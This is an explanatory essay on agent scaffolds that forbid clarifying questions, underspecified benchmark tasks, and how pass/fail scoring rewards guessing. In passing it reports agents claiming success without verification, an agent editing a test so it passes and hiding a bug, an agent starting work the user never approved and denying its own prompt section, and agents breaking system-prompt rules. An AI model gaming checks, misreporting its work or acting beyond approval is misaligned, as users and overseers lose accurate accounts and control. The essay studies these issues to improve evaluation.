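# Scaffold instructions that forbid agents to ask questions, and evaluation tasks that leave details out

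## Agents, scaffolds and underspecified tasks

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act on a computer as well as write text. Companies and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are marked automatically. Usually nobody is available to answer questions during a benchmark run, and in some runs the agent's standing instructions also forbid it to ask any. These limits don't matter much when the task is complete, but some tasks leave out a fact that the marking depends on, and then the agent can only search for it, guess it or give up. A wrong guess counts as a failure of the model, though the task's author may be equally responsible.

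### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model produces a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message, which returns control to the user.

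That message may report a finished job, but Bolin notes that it may also be a follow-up question. The plain loop does not distinguish between the two, since both are text without a tool call. This does no harm when a person is there to read the question and answer it. In an unattended run, software that treats any such message as the end of the job will grade whatever the agent has done so far. Some products have a separate channel for questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, mention the AskUserQuestion tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

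The scaffold, also called the harness, is everything around the model. According to Anthropic's post about running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software tasks, a scaffold generates the prompts, turns the model's output into actions, and feeds the result of each action into the next prompt. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop and decides when to stop, but notes that several products use "harness" for both. The distinction matters mostly to people who train models, and "scaffold" can refer to both.

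A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A no-question instruction in the scaffold (text telling the agent not to ask the user questions, or that no user can answer) is therefore part of what the benchmark measures.

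### Hidden tests

Much of the evidence on incomplete tasks comes from software engineering, particularly from SWE-bench, which *SpecBench* (2026) calls the de facto standard for evaluating coding agents. Its tasks are drawn from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in "issues", and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue that developers have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from just before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests that came with it.

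When the agent stops, the evaluation software collects its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed on the old code and pass on the developers' repair, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if the patch passes both groups, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the best models had passed 80% by January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had judged to be sound.

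Hidden tests check what the code does, so a patch can pass without resembling the developers' own. But some tests check for details missing from the task description. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether this was a mistake. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, including two version numbers, that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent could sensibly respond to the report by making the `copy` argument work and still fail the test. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible, and created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove such tasks.

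### Missing information and double meanings

The scikit-learn task is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information that even an expert would need to be sure of the intended solution. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition, taken from the rubric for OpenAI's reviewers. The wording of an ambiguous task, by contrast, allows two or more reasonable readings, even if nothing seems to be missing.

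Trinh and colleagues give examples of underspecified and ambiguous database queries. A request to count "quick pit stops" in motor-racing data is underspecified if nobody has said how many seconds count as quick. A request for "countries in the Middle East" is ambiguous because users differ over which countries belong. The paper also includes contradictory requests, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California. In practice the categories overlap, since a missing threshold also leaves several readings open. Researchers do not always use the terms consistently. For example, the tasks in Ambig-SWE are underspecified, despite the name.

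What the agent should do depends more on where the missing fact is. An agent that does not know which file to change can search the code for it, and one without an error message can often run the program to produce the error. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call file locations "navigational" information and consider questions about them largely redundant. They distinguish this from "informational" details, which concern the nature of the error or the behaviour the user expects. Reading the code can help with these too, but code that behaves wrongly is a poor guide to what its users want. If only the person who made the request knows how many seconds count as a quick pit stop, the agent cannot find that number by reading.

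*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined 112 SWE-bench issues that reviewers had rated as seriously underspecified. It sorted the missing information into error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps for reproducing the fault, and software versions. Implementation details were missing in 37% of the issues, reproduction steps in 12% and versions in only 3%. The paper also points out that users can't answer every question. Someone who reports a crash can probably supply the error message but is unlikely to know the internal state of the cache manager, so there are some gaps that neither the code nor the user can fill.

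### Four options and one example

An agent that lacks a fact it needs can look for it, ask the user, guess, or abstain, which means declining to submit a solution because the task doesn't give enough information. The appendix to Ambig-SWE gives an example of such a gap. For that experiment, GPT-4o shortened real issues from SWE-bench Verified until the important details were gone. One shortened issue reports that a method fails on Python 3 byte input, while its counterpart handles both text and binary modes, but the issue doesn't name the method. (Python 3 treats text and raw bytes as separate types, so code that expects text can fail on bytes.) The method is `Header.fromstring` from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, and it builds the descriptive header of an astronomical data file from a string.

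The agent would have a decent chance of finding the method by searching the library for pairs of methods of which only one accepts bytes. Astropy's current documentation page, *Headers*, describes `Header.fromfile` as similar to `Header.fromstring`, so the pair fits the word "counterpart" well. The agent could then pass bytes to `Header.fromstring` and see that it fails. This would be good evidence that it had found the right method, but not proof, because a large library may contain another pair with the same fault. Searching also costs money. Claude Sonnet 4 explored so much when details were missing that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on 100 of the shortened issues instead of all 500.

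An agent that can ask for the method's name gets it in one exchange. In the runs that allowed questions, GPT-4o played the user. Its prompt contained the full issue and an instruction to reply that it did not have the information if a question was unrelated or it was unsure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method had the problem and requested an example of an input that failed. The simulated user named `Header.fromstring` and said the input should contain full header data as bytes, but it had no specific example. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nearly the same questions and got the same name. Asking took little effort and removed the doubt that a search would have left, although it is fair to object that the agent should have searched for this detail first. The same question does not help in a run where nobody can reply.

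An agent can guess openly or silently. It might repair `Header.fromstring` and say in its closing message that it had assumed this was the method, or it might make the same repair without the note. Both repairs earn the same mark, because the note has no effect on the hidden tests. If the agent instead repairs another method that also rejects bytes, the hidden tests for `Header.fromstring` fail and the task counts as unresolved, even if the repair is good. The agent may still report success, since it never sees the tests. Trinh and colleagues object that an agent that picks the right method by luck gets full marks, the same as one that asks first.

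Even an agent that chooses the right method has to guess which encoding to use when converting bytes to text. Astropy now uses Latin-1 because it preserves any invalid bytes in a malformed file, although the file format permits only plain ASCII characters in headers. An agent that insisted on strict ASCII would have a defensible reason, but its code would behave differently on damaged files. Whether it failed the task for that reason would depend on whether a hidden test included a damaged file.

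An agent that abstains submits no patch and explains that the issue does not identify the method. For `Header.fromstring` that looks overcautious, given how much a search can find. For the quick pit stops, with nobody to ask, it would be right. Both abstentions would count as zero in the resolve rate, the same as a wrong patch. A guess with a 5% chance of being right resolves 0.05 of a task on average, so abstaining can never beat guessing under this scoring. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a correct pause should earn credit, which would first require benchmark builders to agree on which tasks call for one. Outside a benchmark, guessing can be worse than abstaining, because a wrong action can do damage. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that earlier research on abstention dealt mainly with answering questions in text, where a mistake has no such side effects.

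### Runs without people

Evaluators have practical reasons for leaving people out of evaluations. Anthropic points out that automated evaluations are reproducible, can run after every change to an agent, and can cover thousands of tasks without affecting real users. Human grading is slow and expensive. The number of runs also grows quickly. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) draws on records from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating-system kernel from source. One snapshot of those records contains 28,801 trials and $105,933 of logged spending on agents, or less than $4 a trial. Five minutes of a person's time for each trial would have added 2,400 hours. People also differ in how they answer, so a comparison between two models would partly depend on who answered the agents' questions.

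All this works if the tasks are complete. When they leave details out, a wrong guess could be the fault of the model or of the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if agents succeed at a task exactly when they have the ability it is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if it records a success exactly when the agent has succeeded. The shortened Astropy issue may lack task validity, since a capable programmer could pick the wrong method. The scikit-learn test lacks outcome validity because it rejects reasonable fixes.

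Anthropic tends to blame the test. It cites a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without giving a file path, although the tests required a particular one, so an agent could fail "through no fault of its own". On this view, the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Trinh and colleagues start from the example of an experienced engineer, who asks questions about a vague specification before writing any code. If noticing a gap is part of the job, then an agent that fills it with a confident assumption has a weakness that a benchmark made only of complete tasks will never reveal.

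Both positions are reasonable, but the second applies only if the agent had someone to ask and permission to ask them. Otherwise, a silent guess has at least three possible causes. The agent may have obeyed an instruction not to ask questions, it may have had no one who could answer, or it may have learned in training to continue without asking, even when a user is willing to answer. The first cause comes from the scaffold, the second from the evaluation setup, and only the third from the model itself. All three result in the same failed test, so separating them takes experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

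## What scaffolds tell agents about asking the user

An agent that silently guesses at a missing detail can be following instructions only if its scaffold discourages questions. Some scaffolds have no rule about them. Others forbid questions in the prompt, answer every question with the same discouraging reply, describe the user as absent, or disable the tool for asking. Several of these restrictions come from evaluations, where nobody could have answered, but some come from products whose users may be available to answer.

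### Scaffolds without a rule

Two scaffolds behind many SWE-bench results appear not to mention asking the user questions. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced one of the first agents built for the benchmark. The paper describes an opening prompt that covers the setting, the available commands and the required response format, with no rule for or against questions. The format probably discourages them anyway, because SWE-agent chooses its next prompt partly by whether the last response was well formed. A question without a command would presumably fail that check, and the agent would get a correction about formatting instead of an answer.

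Its smaller successor, mini-SWE-agent, has no question tool in benchmark runs. Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent*, which documents how to run the scaffold inside another evaluation framework, calls this "unattended mode". SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models on a leaderboard called Bash Only, where every model gets only a command line. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a test of whether agents follow a project's contribution rules, prints a modified version of the prompt, in which the agent is a software engineer "interacting continuously with a computer by submitting commands". According to the paper, the standard version also keeps the agent away from tests and configuration files, lets it install missing tools and asks for a patch at the end. The paper lists no instruction about asking questions.

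Other researchers reuse these prompts. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), whose agent writes its own tools as it works, uses mini-SWE-agent's prompt with minimal changes, so an omission in one scaffold can affect the results of several. The prompt doesn't forbid questions. An agent that guesses silently in a run like this may have inferred from the commands-only format that nobody would answer, or it may have guessed out of habit.

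### Canned replies

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, uses a function to answer an agent's messages during evaluations, according to *Evaluation Harness*, its guide for people who build benchmarks. Commands and code go through the usual agent loop. If the software can't run an action, usually because it is a message to the user, OpenHands calls `user_response_fn`. The agent receives the text this function returns as the user's reply, and the loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches its step limit.

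The guide includes an example of this function from the SWE-bench evaluation. The canned reply is a request to continue with whatever approach the agent thinks suitable and, if it has solved the task, to send its answer in a message and then run an exit command. The last line is "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". The reply does not depend on the agent's message, so a question about a missing method name gets the same response as a progress report or an announcement that the work is done.

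It does count the user messages in the run so far, and once there are two, the reply also includes the option to give up by running the exit command. A comment in the code says this option is for agents that have tried to talk to the user three times. That is correct if the count covers only earlier canned replies, but if OpenHands also records the task as a user message, the option appears one message sooner. This is a crude form of abstention, because the agent runs the same command whether it has solved the task or abandoned it, and it doesn't have to name the missing fact.

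An agent sees the ban on questions only in the canned reply, which it receives after it has written something. The reply can explain why an agent stopped asking, but an agent that guesses the missing details right away never sees it, so something else must explain why that agent didn't ask.

OpenHands says the function makes behaviour consistent across runs and prevents agents from getting stuck while they wait for a person. Both are good reasons to send some reply, but neither requires forbidding questions. A reply that said nobody was available and asked the agent to list its assumptions would keep the run moving just as well. The guide leaves the function for benchmark builders to supply, so they can write such a reply themselves or connect a simulated user. The page has no date, but its sample settings name a model from October 2024.

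Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a milder default. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, also undated, describes a standard agent that works until it calls a tool named `submit()`. If the model produces a turn without a tool call, Inspect sends a message asking it to proceed "using your best judgement" and reminding it to submit if it has finished. The message is meant to prevent stalled loops, since models sometimes forget to call a tool, or write that they are about to submit and then don't. UK AISI regards this as typically an oversight.

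A clarifying question gets the same message, since Inspect checks only whether the turn contained a tool call. As in OpenHands, the message doesn't supply the missing detail, but it also doesn't include an instruction to stop asking, and Inspect's default prompt has no rule about questions. Evaluators can replace the message or supply a function that determines after each turn whether to continue. They can also switch off the `submit()` tool, in which case the run ends by default at the first turn without a tool call, even if the agent only asks a question in that turn.

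### Bans in the prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for the model's release in August 2025, includes a block of prompt text for developers who want the model to work more independently and hand back to the user less often. It says, "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions", because the agent can always adjust later. The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it for the user once the work is done.

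This instruction stops the agent from asking the user questions but still lets it say what it assumed. An agent that follows the whole block states its assumptions in the closing message, where the user can catch a wrong one. The justification is weaker in a benchmark, because an agent can adjust later only if someone tells it that the assumption was wrong.

OpenAI recommends different thresholds for asking the user, depending on the action. In the guide's shopping example, an agent should ask for clarification much more readily before a payment than before a search. In a coding product, it should ask more readily before deleting a file than before searching for text. This advice is outside the block, so a developer who copies only the block gets the ban without the exceptions.

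The guide also describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adjusted its prompt. Cursor's team found that GPT-5 occasionally stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which caused unnecessary friction in longer tasks. They wrote that the agent should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan" and should instead make the change and let the user accept or reject it. This works well when the agent only needs permission, since the user can reject a proposed edit with one click. When the agent is missing information, it works less well, because the user may not notice a wrong guess in a large change, and if they do reject it, they still have to explain what they wanted.

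OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), the template for Codex's Execute mode, is stricter. It is meant for well-specified tasks but also covers gaps: "When information is missing, do not ask the user questions." The agent should make a sensible assumption, continue, and state the assumption briefly in its final message. A mirror of the Codex code preserves the template as of 2 April 2026, but the wording may be older, since the change on that date reorganised files.

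The template forbids questions even though it states that "The user is right here with you", which it gives as a reason to hurry, because the user is waiting while the agent reads files. It instructs the agent to spend a few seconds on most turns and no more than 60 seconds on research. Because the template discourages searching for missing details and forbids asking about them, the agent can often only guess. The template also instructs the agent to treat a suggestion as accepted if the user does not react. That may be fair when someone is reading along, but in an unattended run every suggestion would count as accepted.

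It is unclear how many people used this template. By then OpenAI had reduced the modes Codex users could choose to Plan and Default, and it kept Execute in the code for compatibility with older software. But since February, Default mode had included a similar instruction to make assumptions.

### A user described as absent

Claude Code's instructions include a paragraph that discourages the agent from asking questions, on the grounds that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task", so a question would block the work. That claim about the user can be false. Under these instructions, the agent should proceed without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope that the user must decide. Milco published the paragraph in *Proceed Without Asking* in July 2026, after a week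 of frustration with an agent that kept starting work nobody had approved.

The agent produced the text when Milco asked why it was behaving this way. Models don't reliably report their own prompts, and on Milco's work account the agent said it had no such section. So Milco searched the Claude Code program file and found the paragraph in two places. This is good evidence that Anthropic wrote it, and the match with the agent's version suggests that it was active in Milco's session, but neither shows which other users get it. Milco concluded that the program inserts the paragraph only in some configurations, and guessed that Anthropic might be withholding it from enterprise accounts or testing it on some users.

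Milco objects that the claim was untrue. Milco was at the keyboard, with the program in manual mode, and could have answered. In an unattended benchmark run, the same paragraph would be accurate and useful, since it would keep the agent from waiting for a reply that could not come. In a product, it removes the agent's reason to ask even though the user is still there. If an agent asked few questions in an experiment that used this text, the result would not show whether it was obeying the instruction not to ask or reasoning sensibly from a false belief about the user.

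Most of the paragraph is about asking permission, and it gives "Want me to…?" and "Shall I…?" as examples of what not to write. It doesn't separately address questions that ask for a fact, such as "Which method fails?". Taken literally, though, its statement that the user cannot answer questions covers these too.

Anthropic's undated announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives reasons for interrupting users less, though it deals with permission prompts and not requests for missing facts. Auto mode lets the agent carry out many actions without waiting for the user's approval. Anthropic says this lets tasks run longer without a break, and that users of the mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose the mode, so they may already have differed from the others. The figure also does not measure how many of the pull requests were what the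 user wanted.

### Blocked question tools

Codex has a tool named `request_user_input` that lets the agent ask the user a question and suggest answers. For part of 2026, Codex refused to run it in most modes. *Reject request_user_input outside Plan/Pair* (Cunningham, 2026) describes the first general restriction, dated 26 January. Codex already rejected the tool in two modes, but developers had since added others where it still worked, including one called Code. The change allowed the tool only in Plan mode, where the agent discusses a plan before it edits anything, and in Pair Programming mode. The stated aim was to keep the tool out of modes it was not intended for, including any added later.

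A week later, a second change removed Pair Programming from the list. Cunningham (2026), in *Improve Default mode prompt (less confusion with Plan mode)*, explained that the tool's description and the software's behaviour needed to follow the same policy to reduce the model's confusion. An agent that called the tool in Default mode would now get an error that it was unavailable there. The Default prompt also told the agent this in advance, and instructed it to put execution first and work from assumptions.

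OpenAI kept the tool, and the agent could still read its description, which now limited the tool to Plan mode. In other modes, the agent could ask questions in an ordinary message. *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, complains that this is a poor substitute, since people scroll past questions in the chat or answer them vaguely. In the post's example, a user asks the agent to get the tests passing, and one test expects an order total of $42 where the code now produces $46.20. Either the code or the test could be wrong, and only the user knows which. The agent can make the test pass by editing it, but if the code is wrong, that hides the bug.

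The sources conflict on how long the restriction lasted. OpenAI's release notes, *codex cli* (2026), list the tool as enabled in Default mode from version 0.106.0, dated 26 February. The forum post reports a test of the much later version 0.133.0, in which the tool was still limited to Plan mode and the setting for Default mode was switched off and marked as under development. Perhaps the February release added the option without turning it on for everyone. An evaluator would therefore need the version and settings, as well as the prompt, to know whether Codex could ask questions in a given run.

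Software can also block requests for permission. According to release notes dated 6 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting to Claude Code that refuses any tool call that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. The agent carries on without the call, so the run does not stall.

### Scaffolds that let the agent ask

Other scaffolds let the agent ask the user questions, and some encourage it to. On 21 January, GitHub (2026) announced a plan mode for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. In this mode the agent uses an `ask_user` tool to clarify the scope of a request and confirm its assumptions before writing code. Anthropic mentions Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool in notes from 9 November 2026 in connection with sessions that another program controls, so the tool's use is not limited to a person at a terminal.

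Inspect also has an `ask_user()` tool, although its default continuation message is written as if nobody will answer. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, an undated page whose examples name a GPT-6 model, explains how to include a person in an evaluation. Once the evaluator adds the tool to the agent's list, the agent can send the operator a form with text fields or a set of choices. Inspect can alert the operator by email or Slack, and it records every intervention in the log. The aim is to model more closely how agents work in real settings. The page's standard example is Terminal-Bench 2, so the same benchmark tasks can run with or without someone to ask, depending on how the evaluator sets up the scaffold.

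If an evaluator handles questions through Inspect's separate operator program and no connected copy can display the form, the task pauses until one connects. A person who is asleep for eight hours could hold up a run for that long. OpenHands' canned reply was written to avoid this problem.

OpenAI has since worked on letting agents ask questions without stopping work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) described the feature on 5 September, based on code changes that OpenAI had merged but not yet included in a stable release. The agent submits a question and continues with other steps. The user sees a count of pending questions and can answer when convenient or skip one, in which case the agent gets no reply. This removes much of the case for a ban, since questions no longer block the agent. The agent still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and if it builds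 on a guess that the answer later contradicts, it has to redo the work.

Vaughan reports that a fix for GPT-6 Astra made the guidance on asynchronous questions apply only when `request_user_input` is in the agent's tool list. Without that tool, as in automated sessions, the model asks in the ordinary way and waits. This avoids giving the agent guidance about a tool it doesn't have, but if nobody is there, the question will end the turn. For automated runs, Vaughan suggests banning questions in the project's instruction file and having the agent fill gaps with the most conservative interpretation, marking the decision with a comment in the code. OpenAI's rule is to take the most reasonable interpretation.

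These design differences probably affect how often agents ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that one model asked 31.8% of the time under the Codex scaffold and 10.5% under OpenCode. *AM-Bench* (2026) also compares agents across scaffolds.

### When the task invites questions

A benchmark's task text and its scaffold are often written by different people, and the two can contradict each other. *TOM-SWE* (2025) studies coding agents that build up a picture of their user, and its task prompt encourages the agent to write to the user, including to ask for clarification. One of the agents that received this prompt was CodeAct, the same type of agent that OpenHands' example function was written for. If an evaluator combined this prompt with that function and forgot to replace the function, an agent that asked which method rejects bytes would be told never to ask for human help.

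Both texts would reach the agent as messages from the user, so the same person would seem to have invited questions and then forbidden them. The natural response is to follow the later message and guess. Only someone who read the transcript would know that the agent had asked first.

When the ban is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, the model reads it first. Developers generally train models to give these instructions priority, so the ban may override the invitation before the agent has asked anything. But agents do break such rules. *OctoBench* (2026) collects rules that agents are known to violate, writes them into system prompts and pairs them with requests that pressure the agent to break them. Some of the rules require the agent to work silently. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a ban in the prompt worked, and has to count the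 agent's questions.

If the scaffold blocks only the question tool, an agent given a task that leaves details out may call the tool and get an error. It can then ask in an ordinary message. This is slightly less convenient for the user in an interactive session, but it ends an unattended run that uses the plain loop Bolin described.

Contradictory instructions can also do harm when the agent never asks a question. OpenAI warns that they can damage GPT-5's work more than that of other models, because GPT-5 spends effort trying to reconcile them, while another model might just pick one. The guide's example is a prompt for a medical scheduling assistant. One rule forbids scheduling any appointment without the patient's recorded consent, and another tells the assistant to give an urgent patient the earliest slot without contacting them. This closely resembles the conflict between a task that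 requires a question and a scaffold that forbids asking it. The developer can remove the contradiction, as OpenAI advises, but an agent in the middle of a run has to work with both rules.

Milco created such a conflict on purpose. The remedy in *Proceed Without Asking* is a passage in Claude Code's file of user instructions. It quotes Anthropic's paragraph, says its premise is false, and requires the agent to ask the user about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. The agent then has one text saying that the user cannot answer and another saying that the user is watching. Milco presents this as a temporary patch and gives no results for it. Even if it works, it may correct a rule that permits too few questions by requiring too many, since most programming decisions have more than one defensible answer.

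## How a ban on questions changes a score

A ban on questions can raise an agent's score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what would have happened if the agent had asked. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how.

### A formula for the score

Suppose a share u of a benchmark's tasks are underspecified and the rest are complete. An agent solves a complete task with probability f. On an underspecified task it asks a clarifying question with probability a, its ask rate, and otherwise guesses. A guess succeeds with probability g, and a run in which the agent asks succeeds with probability r. The expected score is then

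S = (1 − u) × f + u × ((1 − a) × g + a × r)

An instruction not to ask questions makes the agent ask less often. When the agent does ask, its success rate depends mostly on the evaluation setup. If the software grades the run as soon as the agent writes a message, the rate is close to 0. If the agent gets a canned reply, it still has to guess, so the rate is about the same as if it had guessed without asking. If a real or simulated user supplies the missing detail, the rate can come close to the rate on tasks that include every detail.

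In practice, an answer doesn't always make up for the missing detail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve at least once in three attempts. By the same measure, it solved 47% of the shortened tasks, and 78% when it could question a simulated user. It asked in only 73% of the runs where it could, so some of the remaining gap comes from runs in which it didn't ask. *AM-Bench* makes the optimistic assumption that the user restores everything the task left out, which sets r equal to f. Its agents get no reply, but for every run in which an agent asks a question, the researchers substitute that agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

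### Two models under three designs

Suppose u is 0.4 and f is 0.8 for both of two models. (Estimating u for a real benchmark takes human reviewers.) Model A never asks, and 30% of its guesses succeed. Model B asks on 80% of the underspecified tasks, and 25% of its guesses succeed. Complete tasks add 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to each model's score. Guessing adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to Model A's score, for a total of 0.60 in every design. Model B's total depends on r.

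| After a question | r for Model B | Model A | Model B | Model B, obeying a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The scaffold sends a canned reply | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A user answers | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Model A leads by ten points if questions end the run and trails by 14 if a user answers them. The ban raises Model B's score by eight points in the first case, lowers it by 16 in the second, and makes no difference with canned replies. Model B overtakes Model A at any r above about 0.31, so it doesn't need especially good answers. The value of u affects only the size of the gap here, because both models do equally well on complete tasks. *AM-Bench* reports a similar reversal between two scaffolds once it credits their questions.

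The formula assumes that Model B asks about underspecified tasks at random. A model that asked only when its guess would have failed would lose nothing by asking, even if every question ended the run. The formula also assumes that neither model asks about complete tasks. If Model B asked about 10% of them and each question ended the run, it would lose another 4.8 points. A ban would prevent that loss, which would be a real improvement.

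### One added line in a real benchmark

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how a ban on questions changes scores on BFCL, a leaderboard for models that call software tools. One part of BFCL has 800 scripted conversations. In half of them, one turn lacks a value or a tool that the request needs, and under the benchmark's task definition the model should ask for it. The scorer skips that turn, and the scripted user supplies the missing item on the next turn, whatever the model wrote. Asking once therefore doesn't lower the score, but if the model asks again when it is supposed to call a tool, it gets no answer and fails the whole conversation.

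Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act directly and not ask questions. Its official score on conversations with a missing value rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Gains ranged from 13.5 to 23.5 points across the two incomplete categories and their complete counterparts.

They also tested whether the model's judgement had improved, using pairs of requests that were identical except for the missing item. They measured how often the model attempted an action that changes something, such as placing an order, when the request was complete, and how often it held back when the request was incomplete. The average of these two rates is the model's decision accuracy. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. The added line changed GPT-5.4's decision accuracy by 1.1 points (confidence interval −2.5 to +4.8), so there was no detectable improvement. With the line added, the model attempted an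 action on 22.8% of incomplete requests, up from 11.4%.

Some of the gain was probably deserved. Without the ban on questions, GPT-5.4 attempted the action on only 83.4% of the complete requests, so it sometimes failed to act when it had all the information it needed. The ban reduced these failures but also led to more unwarranted actions, and the official score mainly reflected the benefit.

GPT-5.4 also had the highest decision accuracy of seven models, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth by official score on the same conversations. The confidence intervals of the top models overlap, so its lead in accuracy is uncertain. The two rankings can differ because the official score also depends on how well a model carries out the other turns. Even so, anyone who used the official score to find a model that is good at deciding when to ask would have passed over GPT-5.4.

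### When to guess and when to ask

Outside a benchmark, the choice depends on what mistakes and questions cost. Let a correct result be worth 1, a wrong one cost c, and a question cost q. Pu and colleagues count three things towards q: the interruption, the delay, and the trust a user loses in an agent that asks too much. Suppose a user is available and an answer raises the chance of success from g to f. Guessing is then worth g − (1 − g) × c on average, and asking is worth f − (1 − f) × c − q. The agent should guess only if

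(f − g) × (1 + c) < q

The left side is the value of the answer. With f at 0.8, g at 0.3 and no penalty for a wrong result, it is 0.5, so guessing makes sense only if the burden of asking outweighs half the value of a finished task. If the penalty for a wrong result is three times the value of a correct one, the answer is worth 2, and the agent should nearly always ask. But if a search of the code has already raised g to 0.78, the answer is worth 0.02 without a penalty, and even a short interruption may outweigh it.

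*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces the idea of weighing the expected benefit of acting against that of asking to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000. People seem to do something roughly like this. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues gave 118 participants vague requests and had them rate how likely they were to act or to ask. A mistake might mean opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. More serious mistakes raised the rating for asking by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Having two possible targets instead of one raised it by about 20 points, and adding a third had no detectable further effect. The participants therefore took into account how serious a mistake would be, but whether there was any doubt about the target affected their ratings much more.

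The rule changes if the user can correct a wrong result afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that estimates the net value of asking and of acting, and asks only if asking has the higher value. When users could correct it easily, the assistant often calculated that asking had no advantage over acting first. In the simplest case, a correction takes the user k units of effort and completely repairs a wrong guess. Guessing then takes (1 − g) × k units on average, while asking always takes q. If a correction takes no more effort than an answer, guessing first is better for any g above 0.

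This is the best argument for OpenAI's advice that an agent should make an assumption and adjust later. The advice works only if the user notices the mistake and can reverse it, which is true of a badly named variable but not of a deleted database.

### Why pass/fail grading rewards guessing

Pass/fail grading sets c to 0, so abstaining can never beat guessing. If nobody replies, asking can't beat guessing either, because r is then about g at best. Guessing is therefore the best choice whenever g is above 0.

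Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a general version of this for abstention. The model knows that the grader gives 1 or 0 and that abstaining always gets 0, but it doesn't know which answers the grader accepts. Because the grader accepts at least one of a finite number of possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right, and so a higher expected score than abstaining. According to the paper, such grading also gives no credit for requests for clarification, and SWE-bench is among the benchmarks that use it.

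If each wrong answer carries a penalty of c, guessing beats abstaining only when g, the chance of guessing correctly, is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A penalty can also reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives it a score of −56.2, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions called for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

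These questions were about facts, whereas the user may be the only one who knows what an underspecified task leaves out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledges that its definition of an error does not cover a user who asks about phones but means landlines. That limits its account of how errors arise in training. The result about guessing still applies, because it requires only that the model be unsure what the grader will accept, as an agent is when the tests are hidden.

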